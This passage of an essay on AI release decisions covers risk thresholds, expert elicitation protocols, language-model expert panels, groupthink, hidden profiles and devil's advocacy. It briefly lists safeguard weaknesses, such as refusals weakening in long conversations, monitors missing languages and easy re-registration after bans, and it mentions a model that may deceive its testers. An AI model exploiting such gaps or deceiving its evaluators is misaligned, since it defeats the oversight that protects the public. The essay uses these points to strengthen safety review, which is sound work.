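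Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, because no test can reduce a probability to zero. A company can use the loss ratio to give the phrase a workable meaning. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a Critical model under ordinary safeguards carries a 10% probability of severe harm, and releasing any other model carries 0.1%. The overall risk passes the 2% threshold once the chance that the model is Critical reaches about 19%. The company should then hold the model or strengthen its safeguards, even though the model is probably not Critical. It can also use the ratio to decide how many objections should be enough to hold a model.

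OpenAI uses a similar default for alarms during training and testing. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The time limit keeps the activity from continuing for as long as people disagree. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, by contrast, managers expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

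### The cost of too much caution

A low threshold depends on a sound estimate of H, and safety reviewers may not see every loss that a hold causes. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

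Delay can leave people exposed to other dangers too. Defenders who lack a model as good as Astra at finding software flaws may leave those flaws open for attackers. The OECD chapter describes a similar tradeoff in global warming, where postponing action avoids spending money that can't be recovered but lets irreversible damage build up. An estimate of H should include the harm that a model could have prevented during the delay.

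*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this argument much further. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But superintelligence would bring far greater benefits than one more model, and the paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. Counting future generations too would increase the loss from a catastrophe that prevented them from living. The argument gives a company no reason to rush a routine launch, but it shows how much the answer depends on what goes into L and H.

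L is smaller if a competitor may soon release a model that would cause the same harm, because holding this one would then prevent less of it. At a 50% chance of such a release, the loss that a hold can prevent falls from 49H to 24.5H, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 3.9%. At a 90% chance, the threshold rises to about 17%. Gan's deadline for delay is based on a similar concern. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped.

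But every developer can make this argument about the others. Two companies might both release models that each would have held back if the other had, because each thinks the other is almost certain to launch. A competitor's model may also have different abilities or better safeguards, in which case its release would not cause the same harm. A company that wants a higher threshold because of its rivals should therefore estimate how likely they are to release, how soon, and how much of the same harm their models would cause.

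## Collect estimates separately before anyone argues

A release threshold is only useful if reviewers give their own estimates. Suppose the five reviewers meet before writing anything down. Three put the risk at 1% or less, and the fourth says 3%. The fifth had privately settled on 20% but says 3% after hearing the others, so nobody else learns that one reviewer was alarmed. The plain average falls from 4.9% to 1.5%, below the 2% threshold, and the company releases a model it would have held.

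If all five had written their estimates down first, the chair would have seen the 20% and could have asked the reason for it. Written first estimates also let the company see later who changed their mind. Structured elicitation requires writing estimates down first. Three well-known protocols all start with private estimates and differ mainly in how much contact they allow between participants afterwards.

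### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Delphi is the oldest of the three. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s, and two of them, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, published an experiment with it in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Each expert reads the same briefing and, working alone, writes down a probability and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree and the reasons behind the outlying estimates. Each expert then revises or keeps the estimate, again alone, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle. Since the experts never meet, they can't defer to whoever speaks first. In a small company, though, they may still guess who wrote an argument from its subject, such as virology.

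IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) modifies Delphi by letting the experts talk to one another. They study the evidence and make private estimates, see one another's figures and reasons, and discuss them with a facilitator. Each then makes a second private estimate, which doesn't have to agree with the others, and the facilitator combines the second estimates by a formula. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, test arguments and share evidence.

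Under IDEA, reviewers also estimate quantities in four steps. A reviewer estimating what share of jailbreak attempts will succeed gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then their confidence that the true share lies between the two limits. The more familiar method is to ask everyone for a range at a set confidence level, such as 90%, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

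Because each reviewer chooses a different confidence level, the facilitator has to put the ranges on a common scale before comparing them. A simple way is to stretch each side in proportion. If l is the lowest value, b the best guess and c the stated confidence, the lower limit of an 80% range is:

b − (b − l) × 80% / c

If a reviewer gives a low of 4%, a high of 16% and a best estimate of 8%, with 60% confidence in the range, stretching it to 80% confidence gives about 2.7% to 18.7%. For a very small probability, stretching can push the lower limit below zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fitting each expert's answers to a curve that stays between 0 and 1.

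The confidence step works best for quantities that someone could later measure, such as a success rate. A single release either leads to severe harm or doesn't, so nobody can check whether a reviewer's range contained the "true" probability. A best guess and a range are enough for estimating the probability of severe harm.

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF. The experts first study a shared file of evidence. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a middle value that is as likely to be too high as too low, and usually the points that split each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator shows everyone's answers to the group, and the experts discuss them. They then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator turns this into a probability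 curve and shows the experts what it implies, and they adjust it.

SHELF gives the company one agreed curve, but the curve doesn't show whether any reviewer conceded in the final stage. IDEA seems a better fit for a launch panel. Reviewers can share evidence directly, rather than only through written summaries as in pure Delphi, and each still gives a separate final estimate.

### Ask about an event, a period and a condition

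No protocol can rescue a question such as "is it safe?", because nothing that happens later could show an answer to be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, note that safety cases often end in a claim of this type, for example that deployment "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". As an alternative they suggest a claim that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage. A launch panel also needs a period and a condition. It might ask:

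*If the company releases the model to all paying customers on 1 December, with the safeguards in the Safeguards Report, what is the probability that by the following 30 November its users cause an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and that would not have happened if the company had kept the model internal?*

The last clause limits the question to the risk that release adds. The harm in the question must also match the harm the company used to set its release threshold. A company that set its threshold for a $200 billion catastrophe cannot apply that threshold to an estimate for a $1 billion incident.

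A launch panel should spend time on the wording of a question before anyone makes an estimate, because even a carefully written question can leave out details that experts need. In their pilot study, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. They described the model's ability by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The experts also wanted to know how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model solved the task once or every time. The researchers later dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

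It often helps to split the question into parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separates risk into how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed, and how much harm follows. Suppose one reviewer puts the annual risk at 1% and another at 3%. When the facilitator splits the question, both give each attack a 0.1% chance of success, but the first expects ten attacks a year and the second expects thirty. Ten attacks give 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, and thirty give about 3%. The reviewers now know they disagree only about the number of attacks, and someone can look for evidence on that.

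But every extra part is another chance to be wrong. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence in judgements about the future.

### What the tests of these protocols found

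In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi was more accurate than averaging individuals' separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It did better than groups that talked freely in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

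For companies that usually hold a meeting, the comparison with free discussion matters most, and it rests on only eight studies. Many of the experiments also used students and questions with known answers, and a count of how often Delphi did better doesn't show how much better it did. The review is a good reason to prefer Delphi to an unstructured meeting, but a much weaker reason to trust any particular Delphi estimate of a rare catastrophe, because nobody can run an experiment to test the accuracy of such estimates.

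There is less evidence for IDEA. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Anca Hanea and colleagues as evidence that IDEA's discussion stage improves accuracy. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in 2010 on 79 specialists in fields such as epidemiology and ecology. Ranges that should have contained the right answer 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. The specialists were still overconfident, but less so than people in earlier studies of other formats.

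### Two studies of AI risk

The 2025 study of cyber misuse shows how much work a full elicitation takes. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack but asked human experts about only one, ransomware against small businesses. They approached 43 experts and recruited nine. Each expert had to estimate ten risk factors, such as the number of criminal groups and the chance of getting into a network, at five levels of AI ability. With four numbers for each of these 50 estimates, an expert faced up to 200 numbers and 50 written reasons in each of two rounds.

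The researchers put the work at "weeks or months" for each expert, and they dropped factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI. The work may still have been too much for the experts. Lorenz and Fritz, who later analysed the written reasons, found that the experts had left 13% of them blank. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value supplied and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. A facilitator should ask about answers like these before combining the estimates, because a mistake can shift an average as much as an insight can. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

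*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger exercise, a three-round Delphi with 272 experts that ran from September to November 2025. Each expert considered only those of the 24 risks they knew about, and divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers with the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

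The study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, specifies that experts estimated the chance of each risk causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations added no new AI-specific safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

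Some disagreements survived all three rounds. The experts agreed far more about extreme cases than moderate ones. They met the study's test of consensus 81% of the time when the typical answer was that a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". On severity, they clustered around a middling level of expected harm but still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, which is the most important number for a launch decision. They also disagreed about who should be responsible for some risks, which Saeri and colleagues regard as largely a dispute about values that more data would not settle.

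Part of the remaining disagreement may come from how the questions were worded. The "severe" level stopped at $10 billion in losses and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither level. A second scenario assumed "pragmatic" safeguards without listing them, so experts may have imagined different ones. Later rounds opened with each person's earlier answers filled in. This saved time, but an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the expert reconsidered it.

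### Why narrowing is not proof of learning

Second-round estimates usually lie closer together than first-round ones. This is good if the reviewers have learned from one another's evidence. But estimates also converge when reviewers move towards the middle to avoid standing out, and then the company loses information.

In the pilot study, Murray and colleagues split their experts into two groups that talked separately. The published answers for the fourth task come from three people in Group A and two in Group B. After discussion, Group A's estimates narrowed from 40–60% to 55–60%, and Group B's went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. Members of each group agreed more closely, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25, so at most one group can have moved towards the truth. Group A concluded that a model able to solve such hard exercises would greatly help unskilled criminals.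 Group B thought that real attacks are too messy for success on isolated exercises to matter much. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but a company with only one panel would have seen only the agreement within that panel.

Written reasons may not reveal conformity either. Between the two rounds of the nine-expert study, the spread of the estimates fell by about a quarter on Lorenz and Fritz's measure, but fewer than 1% of the written reasons mentioned the panel's average. A facilitator should ask everyone who changes an estimate to name the fact or argument that moved them. If the reviewer lowers an estimate from 20% to 2% after learning that engineers have fixed the failed safeguard, the lower figure is better. If the reviewer lowered it only because everyone else's was lower, the facilitator should report both estimates.

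### Panels made of language models

Because human panels are slow, some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. Barrett and colleagues proposed a Delphi process run entirely by models to assign probabilities to the parts of a safety case. They argued that outsiders could repeat the process and inspect the reasoning more easily than they could with human experts.

Lorenz and Fritz tested a similar design against results that were already known. They prompted a model to play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The panel saw several AI systems' scores on a hacking benchmark and estimated the score of one more. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error across three benchmarks was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

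These results transfer poorly to a launch. The panels answered in a single round, so the test did not measure whether repeated rounds help. Most of the accuracy also depended on knowing which AI systems were involved. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and real scores turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the panel made its largest error on a system that outperformed every other system it had seen. A company about to release its most capable model is also asking for estimates about a system that outperforms its earlier ones.

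In the nine-expert study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians on most probabilities, but not on open-ended counts. One question asked how many criminal groups would attack if they had the most capable AI, given that ten would attack without it. The human experts' median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. Murray and colleagues ran their own simulated panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its estimates of such quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. A company could therefore raise or lower its risk estimate by changing the model it uses for the panel.

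The bigger danger is that simulated experts share errors. In the first round of Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the nine-expert study, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same character played by two different models differed by 4.8. After one round of feedback, the gap between characters had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Agreement among five characters played by one model may therefore add little to a single answer from that model.

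This went wrong on one question in the rerun. The researchers wanted the average ransom among victims who pay, which the briefing put at $550,000. But the briefing also said that only 30% of victims pay, and the question could be read as including those who pay nothing, which gives an average of $165,000. Four of the five Opus characters started near $165,000. The fifth gave $575,000, which fit the intended meaning. After a summary described one expert as "notably higher", that character cut its estimate to $275,000 because it was an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the character that read the question as intended kept its figure and explained the confusion. After the researchers reworded the question, every character on both panels started within 6% of $550,000.

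This also suggests that a company could use such panels to test its questions before its reviewers see them. It could put the questions to several different models, read their reasoning for signs of ambiguity, and fix the wording. With GPT-5.1, the whole rerun took about 11 minutes and cost about $11. The company should not count the simulated experts as extra reviewers.

### Fit the procedure into the days before a launch

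A three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. OpenAI's two findings on whether Astra was at the Critical level came just over three weeks apart, so a company on that timetable needs a shorter procedure.

The pilot study suggests how short it can be. Murray and colleagues put five questions to their experts in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The researchers count the lack of time among the study's limitations. Some participants also felt pushed towards ever higher estimates because the tasks came in order of difficulty. A company with a week could keep the structure and allow more time for reading:

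1. On the first day, the facilitator sends out the evidence and at most five questions. Reviewers query the wording but give no estimates.
2. On the second day, each reviewer privately sends a best guess, a range and a short reason for each question. The facilitator checks for slips and misreadings.
3. On the third day, reviewers read the anonymous estimates and reasons and then meet for two hours, taking the questions in mixed order.
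4. On the fourth day, each reviewer privately sends a final estimate and names the fact or argument behind any change. The facilitator keeps both sets.

Each reviewer would give about 15 numbers a round, compared with up to 200 in the nine-expert study. Nobody appears to have tested this schedule on a real launch, and four days may be too few for outside assessors who need access to confidential material.

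A developer could spend months collecting risk estimates while its model is still in training. It could ask experts about hypothetical AI systems, each defined by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, as Murray and colleagues did. Once the model's test results arrive, the developer would look up the matching estimates and ask the launch panel only about what the earlier experts had not foreseen.

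Such a table of estimates can't distinguish between models that exceed its hardest task. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a table based on that benchmark would have given OpenAI the same risk estimate for Astra as for any more dangerous model. OpenAI would have needed harder tests and a new round of estimates, or the launch panel would have had only a few days to judge the risk from capabilities beyond the hardest task.

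## Run the discussion so that doubts come out

Private estimates can show the chair that one reviewer is alarmed, but the group still has to learn what that reviewer knows and test it. Groups often fail at this because people keep their doubts to themselves or don't realise that a fact in their own file matters to someone else.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Groupthink* that members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. He used this to explain how able advisers had approved disasters such as the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He thought the danger was greatest when a friendly group shared values, had little contact with outsiders, worked under stress and knew what its leader wanted.

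Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype their opponents. They put pressure on doubters and censor their own doubts, so everyone mistakes silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the leader.

Several of these appear in his account of the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected strongly in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in the meetings. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it. When he asked members for their votes at the most important meeting, he didn't call on Schlesinger. Three officials outside the group also objected, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, didn't pass their objections on. A launch panel could lose an objection in the same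 ways, even if a reviewer had written it down beforehand.

Janis proposed nine remedies, many drawn from the Marshall Plan and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis, which he considered successes. The leader should ask every member to act as a critic and should not state a preference at the start. Members should discuss the question with trusted colleagues in their own units, and outside experts should come to meetings and challenge the group. The organisation can give the same question to several groups under different leaders, or the group can split up and then compare conclusions. Someone should argue against the majority whenever the group weighs its options. If the decision involves a rival, the group should spend time on the rival's warning signals. After reaching a provisional decision, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air any remaining doubts.

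He acknowledged that these remedies have drawbacks. Open criticism can prolong a debate during a crisis and leave people feeling angry or rejected, and involving outside groups increases the risk of leaks. Leaks are a particular concern for an AI developer when the file explains how to defeat a model's safeguards.

### What later tests supported

Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, and it is easier to find faults in a discussion when you know it ended badly. The missile-crisis group, his model of good practice, may also have been less careful than he thought. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports a later reanalysis, which found that the group settled quickly on a tough military response and became careful only when choosing which one.

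Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies and the case histories, which by then included the Challenger launch. He found little support for the idea that close-knit groups are the most at risk. In some experiments, members of close groups held back less than members of looser ones. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, also found that groups containing people who knew one another were better at identifying the culprit in a mystery when each member had different clues, although groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. A company therefore has no good reason to break up a friendly safety team.

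The evidence about leaders is stronger. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders had learned a directive style mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions than groups with more open leaders. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that when directive leaders stated their preferred solution early, groups tended to adopt it, but their members agreed with it less in private. If a chief executive opened a launch meeting by supporting release, the group could likewise appear to agree while its members kept their doubts to themselves.

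These experiments are the best evidence for having leaders speak last, but they don't isolate the effect of speaking order, because the open leaders also encouraged people to take part. One study that Esser reviewed even found that groups considered more alternatives when the leader promoted a solution. Still, a leader loses very little by waiting. If the chief executive's views are already well known, waiting may not be enough, and the executive would do better to stay out of the meeting and read the estimates afterwards.

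Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, were more critical of the theory. They counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, none of which supported the full chain from causes through symptoms to bad decisions. They also noted that experiments on leadership style had not shown that groups perform worse under directive leaders. That point is weaker than it looks because, as Esser points out, Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions. Her study shows that directive leaders reduce how much information a group discusses, but not how much this harms the decision.

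Accountability may also help. Esser describes a 1991 experiment in which some members expected to answer for the group's decision. They found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and were less willing to take risks. A company could get some of this effect by attaching each reviewer's name to a final estimate, although a named reviewer who fears for their job may become more timid.

### When no reviewer has the whole warning

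Groups can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose an attacker must get past a model's refusals, its monitoring and its account checks to cause severe harm. According to the shared briefing, each safeguard stops 90% of attacks. If one serious attempt is certain and the safeguards fail independently, the chance of severe harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Suppose three reviewers have each found a different fault. The first knows that the model's refusals weaken in long conversations, the second that the monitor misses some languages, and the third that banned users can easily open new accounts. Because of these faults, each safeguard stops only 60% of attacks.

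| Faults the group knows about | Chance of severe harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Any one | 0.4% |
| Any two | 1.6% |
| All three | 6.4% |

Each reviewer reports 0.4%, well below the 2% release threshold. An average or a majority vote would lead to release, and nobody has reason to use a veto. The group would have to put all three faults together to see that it should hold the model.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In the classic experiment, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In the other groups, each student read only two of the best candidate's good points, though the four students together had all eight.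 Only 7 of these 38 groups (18%) chose that candidate.

The researchers had told the students that their colleagues might have different information. Discussion still did not correct the mistake, and individual support for the best candidate fell slightly. All seven groups that chose correctly had started with at least two members who preferred that candidate. This suggests that a lone reviewer with a warning may struggle to change a group's decision.

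Later studies found the same problem. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 of them in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split in this way than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone knew, so inviting more people to the launch meeting does not solve the problem by itself.

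Part of the explanation is probability. Stasser and Titus argued that the more people know a fact, the more likely one of them is to recall and mention it. Suppose each of the three reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of coming up. If each reviewer also has one private fact that the others don't know, the chance that all three private facts will come up is 0.3³, or less than 3%. If the chair asks each reviewer directly what they have found, and this raises the chance of mentioning each fact to 90%, the chance of hearing all three private facts rises to 73%.

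Repetition makes the problem worse. If three reviewers mention the same refusal test, it can sound like three pieces of evidence. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to people's difficulty correcting for such repetition.

Researchers disagree about how much the preference for shared facts matters. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, concluded that the main problem in the discussion was that groups exchanged too little information of any kind. But the remedy is much the same under either explanation. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, gave groups of three a choice between two professors and found that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

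Reviewers may still make the wrong decision after sharing everything they know. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people some information about job candidates and then a written discussion that contained all the rest. The participants still hardly ever identified the best candidate. People who have formed a preference tend to give more weight to information that supports it, so a reviewer who has already settled on release may hear about a fault and dismiss it as minor.

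This is a problem for collecting private estimates first, since writing down an estimate may strengthen a preference. A company can reduce the problem by collecting facts before estimates. On the first day, each reviewer would list any test result, fault or doubt that might be missing from the shared file, and the facilitator would add them. In the example, all three reviewers would then know about all three faults before anyone wrote down a number.

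The chair should also tell everyone which subjects each participant has studied. In a 1995 experiment, Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum found that groups discussed more of the information that only one member had when they knew which member had special knowledge of which subject. The outside organisations that OpenAI gave access to its systems in November 2026 each study something different, so a panel that hears from them needs to know which one to ask about each subject.

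### Have someone attack the plan

Once everyone has the facts, the group still has to challenge the case for release. Devil's advocacy assigns that task to specific people. In the version that David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested in 1986, half of the group writes a recommendation and states the assumptions behind it. The other half looks for everything wrong with it, but doesn't have to propose an alternative. The first half then revises the recommendation, and the exchange continues until both halves can accept it.

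In dialectical inquiry, half the group recommends a plan and the other half builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Suppose the first half recommends a general release because it assumes that monitoring will catch most attackers within a day. The second half assumes that monitoring will miss them for a month, and recommends releasing the model only to customers whose identity the company has checked. The two halves debate the assumptions, agree on which to keep, and base a joint recommendation on those. This takes longer than devil's advocacy, but it can lead the group to a restricted release that it would miss if it argued only about whether to release or hold.

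Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan gave business cases to groups of MBA students. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations than consensus discussion, in which the students talked until they agreed. Dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out good assumptions. But students in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to work together again.

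Schweiger, Sandberg and Paula Rechner repeated the comparison in 1989 with experienced managers, and both forms of structured conflict again led to better decisions than consensus did. The managers worked faster and reacted more favourably with practice, so a company should probably practise either procedure on an ordinary release before using it on a dangerous one.

In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, devil's advocacy led to better decisions than advice from an unchallenged expert. The evidence did not establish the same advantage for dialectical inquiry, or show that either method was clearly better than the other. A launch panel that is short of time would do well to start with devil's advocacy, the simpler procedure.

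Devil's advocacy can also help when each team member holds a critical clue to the best solution, a situation called a hidden profile. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment with such teams, it helped them find the best solution but also caused more personal conflict. The researchers expected it to help less when the profile was harder to uncover, and recommended it only for teams already used to constructive criticism.

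### A critic who means it

An assigned critic may not believe the criticism, and the others in the discussion know this. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who played devil's advocate with people who sincerely disagreed with the majority. The sincere dissenters prompted others to produce more original thoughts and better solutions. People who heard a devil's advocate were more likely to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

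This is compatible with Schweiger's results, because he compared assigned criticism with ordinary consensus discussion, while Nemeth compared it with sincere criticism. An assigned critic seems to be better than none but worse than a sincere one. However, Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions rather than whether people judged risk correctly, and a sincere dissenter can still be wrong.

The company can use the private estimates to find a real critic. In the earlier example, the reviewer who put the risk at 20% should have the chance to present the case for holding the model, with enough time and staff to prepare it. The facilitator should ask that reviewer privately first, since accepting means giving up anonymity. If the reviewer declines, someone else can present the written reasons. The company needs to assign a devil's advocate only if nobody has a serious objection, or if everyone who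 has one is afraid to make it. The role then gives a nervous reviewer some protection, because colleagues can't tell how much of the criticism is the reviewer's own opinion.

Sometimes the sincere dissenter is the person who wants to release the model. If four reviewers want to hold it because of a general sense of alarm, the one who thinks it is safe should get the same time and help.

### Imagine that the launch has failed

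In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, everyone spends a few minutes criticizing the plan. The leader asks the group to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Each person silently writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out. The group uses the reasons to improve the plan.

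Writing and taking turns are probably as useful as imagining the failure. They give each person a reason to mention a fault only they know about without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked for bad news.

The evidence for the technique is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But the study measured the number and kinds of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. It also found that the effect depended on treating the event as certain, regardless of whether people placed it in the past or the future.

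In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is useful if a plan is bad, but it could also lead a launch panel to hold back a safe model. The panel should therefore imagine one failure in which the company released the model and an attack followed, and another in which it held the model back and later learned that defenders had needed it to repair their software. Reviewers should then change their estimates only for reasons that survive scrutiny, not because a story is vivid.

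### AI systems as critics and facilitators

Criticising colleagues can put a person's career at risk, so some researchers have tried using a language model as the critic. In a randomised experiment published in 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues asked groups to make decisions with advice from an AI system. A language model played devil's advocate against either that advice or the majority's opinion. There were signs that challenging the advice helped groups rely on it more appropriately, and the language model usually added little to their workload. It is unclear whether this would hold for a group of specialists with more expertise in the subject than the model.

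*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which a language model facilitated group discussions. Groups of five chose a city for a sporting event, and each member had different facts about the options. The facilitator drew out the less active members, and the groups shared more information. But they were not significantly more likely to choose the best city, and a human facilitator did not solve this problem either. Sharing more facts doesn't seem to be enough if an important one is still missing.

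Groups made up entirely of language models have the same trouble. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested them on puzzles in which the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer even with any one private fact added, as in the example of the three faults. The groups did much worse than a single model that had all the facts.

That suggests a more modest use for AI in a launch review. If secrecy rules allow it, the company could give one model all the reviewers' files and ask which faults would be more dangerous in combination. A person would then check each answer. The company should be wary of using a model closely related to the one under review, since both may miss the same faults. If reviewers disagree about whether the new model deceives its testers, a related model's answer shouldn't settle the question.

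### From the laboratory to a launch meeting

Most of these experiments used students who had no stake in the result and worked together only briefly. Employees have bosses, shares and future projects to think about, so they may hold back more, and protecting dissent could help more than it did in the laboratory. But it could also help less, because launch reviewers have days to read the file and specialists often know what their colleagues work on. Researchers also design hidden profiles to mislead groups, and nobody knows how often the evidence about a real model is split among reviewers in such a misleading way.

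The business experiments are also limited because judges can rate whether a recommendation is well argued, but a well-argued launch can still end in disaster. We can be fairly confident that these procedures bring out more facts and assumptions, but we have much less reason to think they make estimates of a rare catastrophe more accurate.

This favours procedures that take little effort and do little harm if they fail. In the two-hour meeting on the third day of the schedule, the chair might spend the first 20 minutes confirming who has studied what and asking each reviewer what is still missing from the file. The strongest sincere critic could then have 40 minutes to present a case and take questions, followed by 20 minutes for the two premortems. The group would spend the remaining time on the assumptions that still divide it. The chief executive would stay away, and the chair would give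 no opinion until everyone else had spoken. The next morning, before sending their final estimates, reviewers would hold a short second-chance meeting to raise anything they had thought of overnight. If time runs short, the chair should cut the discussion of test results that everyone has already read.

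## Seek consensus without hiding objections

After the discussion and final estimates, the chair still needs a recommendation. Many chairs get one by saying something like "it sounds as if we can release this with the current safeguards" and waiting. If nobody speaks, the chair records a consensus, although most reviewers may never have said what they think.

A unanimous vote is stricter than consensus because each reviewer has to say yes, so one missing answer prevents approval. Consensus also differs from a veto because when any reviewer objects, the others try to answer the objection so that the reviewer drops it.

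Because silence counts as assent, the wording of the proposal can determine the outcome. If five tired reviewers say nothing, the company releases the model when the chair has proposed a release and holds it when the chair has proposed a hold.

A group seeking consensus has to address the evidence of the reviewer who puts the risk at 20%, whereas a majority can outvote that reviewer without addressing it. The recommendation should therefore come with reasons that everyone has heard. People may also accept a consensus decision more readily, as Schweiger's students did, which matters if the release depends on staff enforcing restrictions.

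The weakness is that silence can mean agreement, fatigue or fear. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reviewer has a serious objection to half of a company's launches and voices it 60% of the time when the chair asks whether anyone disagrees. After a silence, the chance that the reviewer is holding back an objection is 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. If asking each reviewer by name raises the 60% to 95%, the chance falls to about 5%. NASA has left unusually detailed records of what silence meant in practice.

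### The night before Challenger

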